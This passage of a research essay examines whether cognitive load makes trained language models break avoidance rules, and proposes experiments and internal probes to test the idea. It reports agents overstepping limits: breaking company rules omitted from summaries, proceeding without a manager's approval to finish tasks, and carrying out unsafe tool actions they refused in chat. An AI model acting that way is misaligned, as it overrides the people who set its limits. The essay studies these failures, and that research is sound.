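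Even if the increase is real, a monitor is an unlikely explanation. Chen attributes it to summaries that presented the pending request as normal while leaving out the rule. In further tests, one model never broke a rule that was visible in a history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. The model broke the rule when it no longer had the instruction, so it was not struggling to hold back a forbidden action.

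The experiment also compared company-specific rules with norms that models usually learn in safety training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Summarising the history raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of the trained norms by only 6. This is the best available evidence that trained avoidance holds up better than instructed avoidance in this situation. Summarising can delete a rule from the prompt, but it doesn't change the weights, where the trained norms are stored.

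Some failures in long runs have little to do with capacity. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) kept agents working on tasks that they could complete only by overriding someone else's authority, for example by proceeding without a manager's approval. The agents had read the rule before almost all the violations, and in most of the runs that the researchers examined, they had also written it down. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that agents facing impossible tasks broke rules less often when a user asked them to justify each action. The agents' avoidance did weaken, but a strong push to finish the task explains this better than overload does.

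Models also don't degrade in a regular way over long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a simulation in which models ran a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model sometimes broke down and rarely recovered, but the breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

Using tools can weaken trained avoidance even without a long history. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared what models said in chat with what they did when they could use tools. They went ahead with up to 66% of the unsafe requests they had refused in chat. A company that tested its chatbot only in conversation could underestimate how often it would act unsafely as an agent. But the paper compared the same trained models in two settings, so it doesn't show that training made unsafe actions more common.

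### The missing test

To find out whether load causes an ironic increase, researchers need to test the same model before and after avoidance training, both with and without load. Suppose that before training, a chatbot insults hostile users in 10% of its replies, or 12% when it has a demanding second task. Training reduces the rate without load to 1%. The table shows two possible results when the trained chatbot gets the second task.

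| | Without load | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Before avoidance training | 10% | 12% |
| After training, if load weakens avoidance | 1% | 5% |
| After training, if load causes an ironic increase | 1% | 16% |

The relevant comparison is with 12%, the chatbot's rate of insults under the same load before training. If the trained chatbot insults people in 5% of replies under load, that is five times its 1% rate without load, and load has added 4 percentage points, compared with 2 before training. A statistical test could correctly find that load has a larger effect on the trained chatbot, but training still prevents 7 of the 12 insults that would otherwise occur in every 100 replies. If the rate under load is 16%, training has added 4 insults per 100 replies. A rate of 11% would be the easiest to misread, because it is above the 10% rate without load before training but still below 12%.

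The researchers should also measure a harmless habit that is about as common as insults were before training, such as quoting proverbs. Training might change how the chatbot responds to load in general, perhaps by making its answers longer and giving both insults and proverbs more opportunities to appear. The specific effect on insults is

(insults after − insults before) − (proverbs after − proverbs before),

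with all four rates measured under load. If proverbs stay at 12%, the effect is (16 − 12) − (12 − 12), or 4 points. If they rise from 12% to 15%, it is only 1 point, and most of the apparent irony was a general change in style. A stronger version would train a second copy to avoid proverbs in the same way. Ironic process theory would then predict extra insults from one copy and extra proverbs from the other.

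The researchers would need about 1,200 replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 16%. The replies should come from many conversations, since repeating a few prompts would mostly show how the chatbot responds to those prompts. The researchers should also count incoherent replies separately. If 16 of 100 replies contain insults and 20 others are incoherent, the insult rate is 16% of all replies but 20% of the coherent ones, and a heavy enough load could make either figure misleading.

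A second task is the best load to start with, because it resembles the human experiments and can leave the hostile message unchanged. The researchers would need to check that the chatbot was doing the task. They could then vary the length of the text, the number of unrelated instructions and the room for reasoning, one at a time and at several levels. They would have to limit reasoning directly, since asking for less doesn't work reliably. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one model used 433 tokens when asked to use 256, and 735 when asked to use 1,024.

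The baseline also needs to be chosen with care, because a model may already avoid some behaviour before its developers specifically train it to. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), three models that had received only pretraining refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of harmful requests. Such a model can still be used to measure what further training adds, but not to show how a model behaves without any avoidance.

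### What internal measurements would add

Counting insults can show an ironic increase but not what caused it. If the trained chatbot reached 16%, researchers would want to know whether anything inside it corresponded to a monitor.

They would first have to confirm that the load had worked as intended. Gupta and colleagues developed a score for this, based on 30 features of a model's activations as it reads a prompt, such as how strongly they respond and how much they change between layers. On new problems, the score distinguished high load from low load almost perfectly when the load was a second task, additional problems or scrambled sentences, but did much less well when the prompt left something for the model to infer. Because the researchers fitted the score separately for each model, it would be safer for checking that load has an effect within each copy of the chatbot than for comparing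 the size of the effect between copies.

Two other measurements would separate recognising an opportunity to insult from avoiding it. A probe could show how strongly the chatbot represents insults. For avoidance, researchers could adapt a measure of refusal that *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) explains. It takes the average activations for harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction *r*. The refusal score for a new request with activations *h* is then

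(*h* · *r*) / |*r*|,

which is higher when the activations point further in that direction. For politeness, the researchers could derive a similar direction by comparing calm replies with insulting ones.

If the theory is right, training should strengthen the model's representation of insults, and load should lower the avoidance score without weakening that representation. If load only weakens avoidance, the score would also fall, but the representation would be no stronger than in the original copy under the same load. If load impairs the model generally, it would probably weaken both, along with the representations of unrelated things such as proverbs.

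The avoidance score is unlikely to explain everything. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the internal signal for refusal was weaker in four of five models when they chose actions than when they chatted, and that a weaker signal predicted unsafe actions. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of those actions in four of the models. Lu and colleagues found that a model gave more harmful answers on average when it moved away from its usual character. However, playing an angel took it about as far away as playing a demon, and the demon was more harmful. So if load moved a chatbot away from politeness, that alone wouldn't show whether it had moved towards insults.

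Researchers could learn more by changing the activations than by measuring them. They could remove the representation of insults from the early layers, where the chatbot is still interpreting the message, without changing the later layers, which choose its words. If a monitor were causing the extra insults, this should lower the trained chatbot's rate of insults under load from 16% towards 12%, with less effect on the original copy. If the rate went up, as it did with France, the representation would be helping to keep the chatbot polite.
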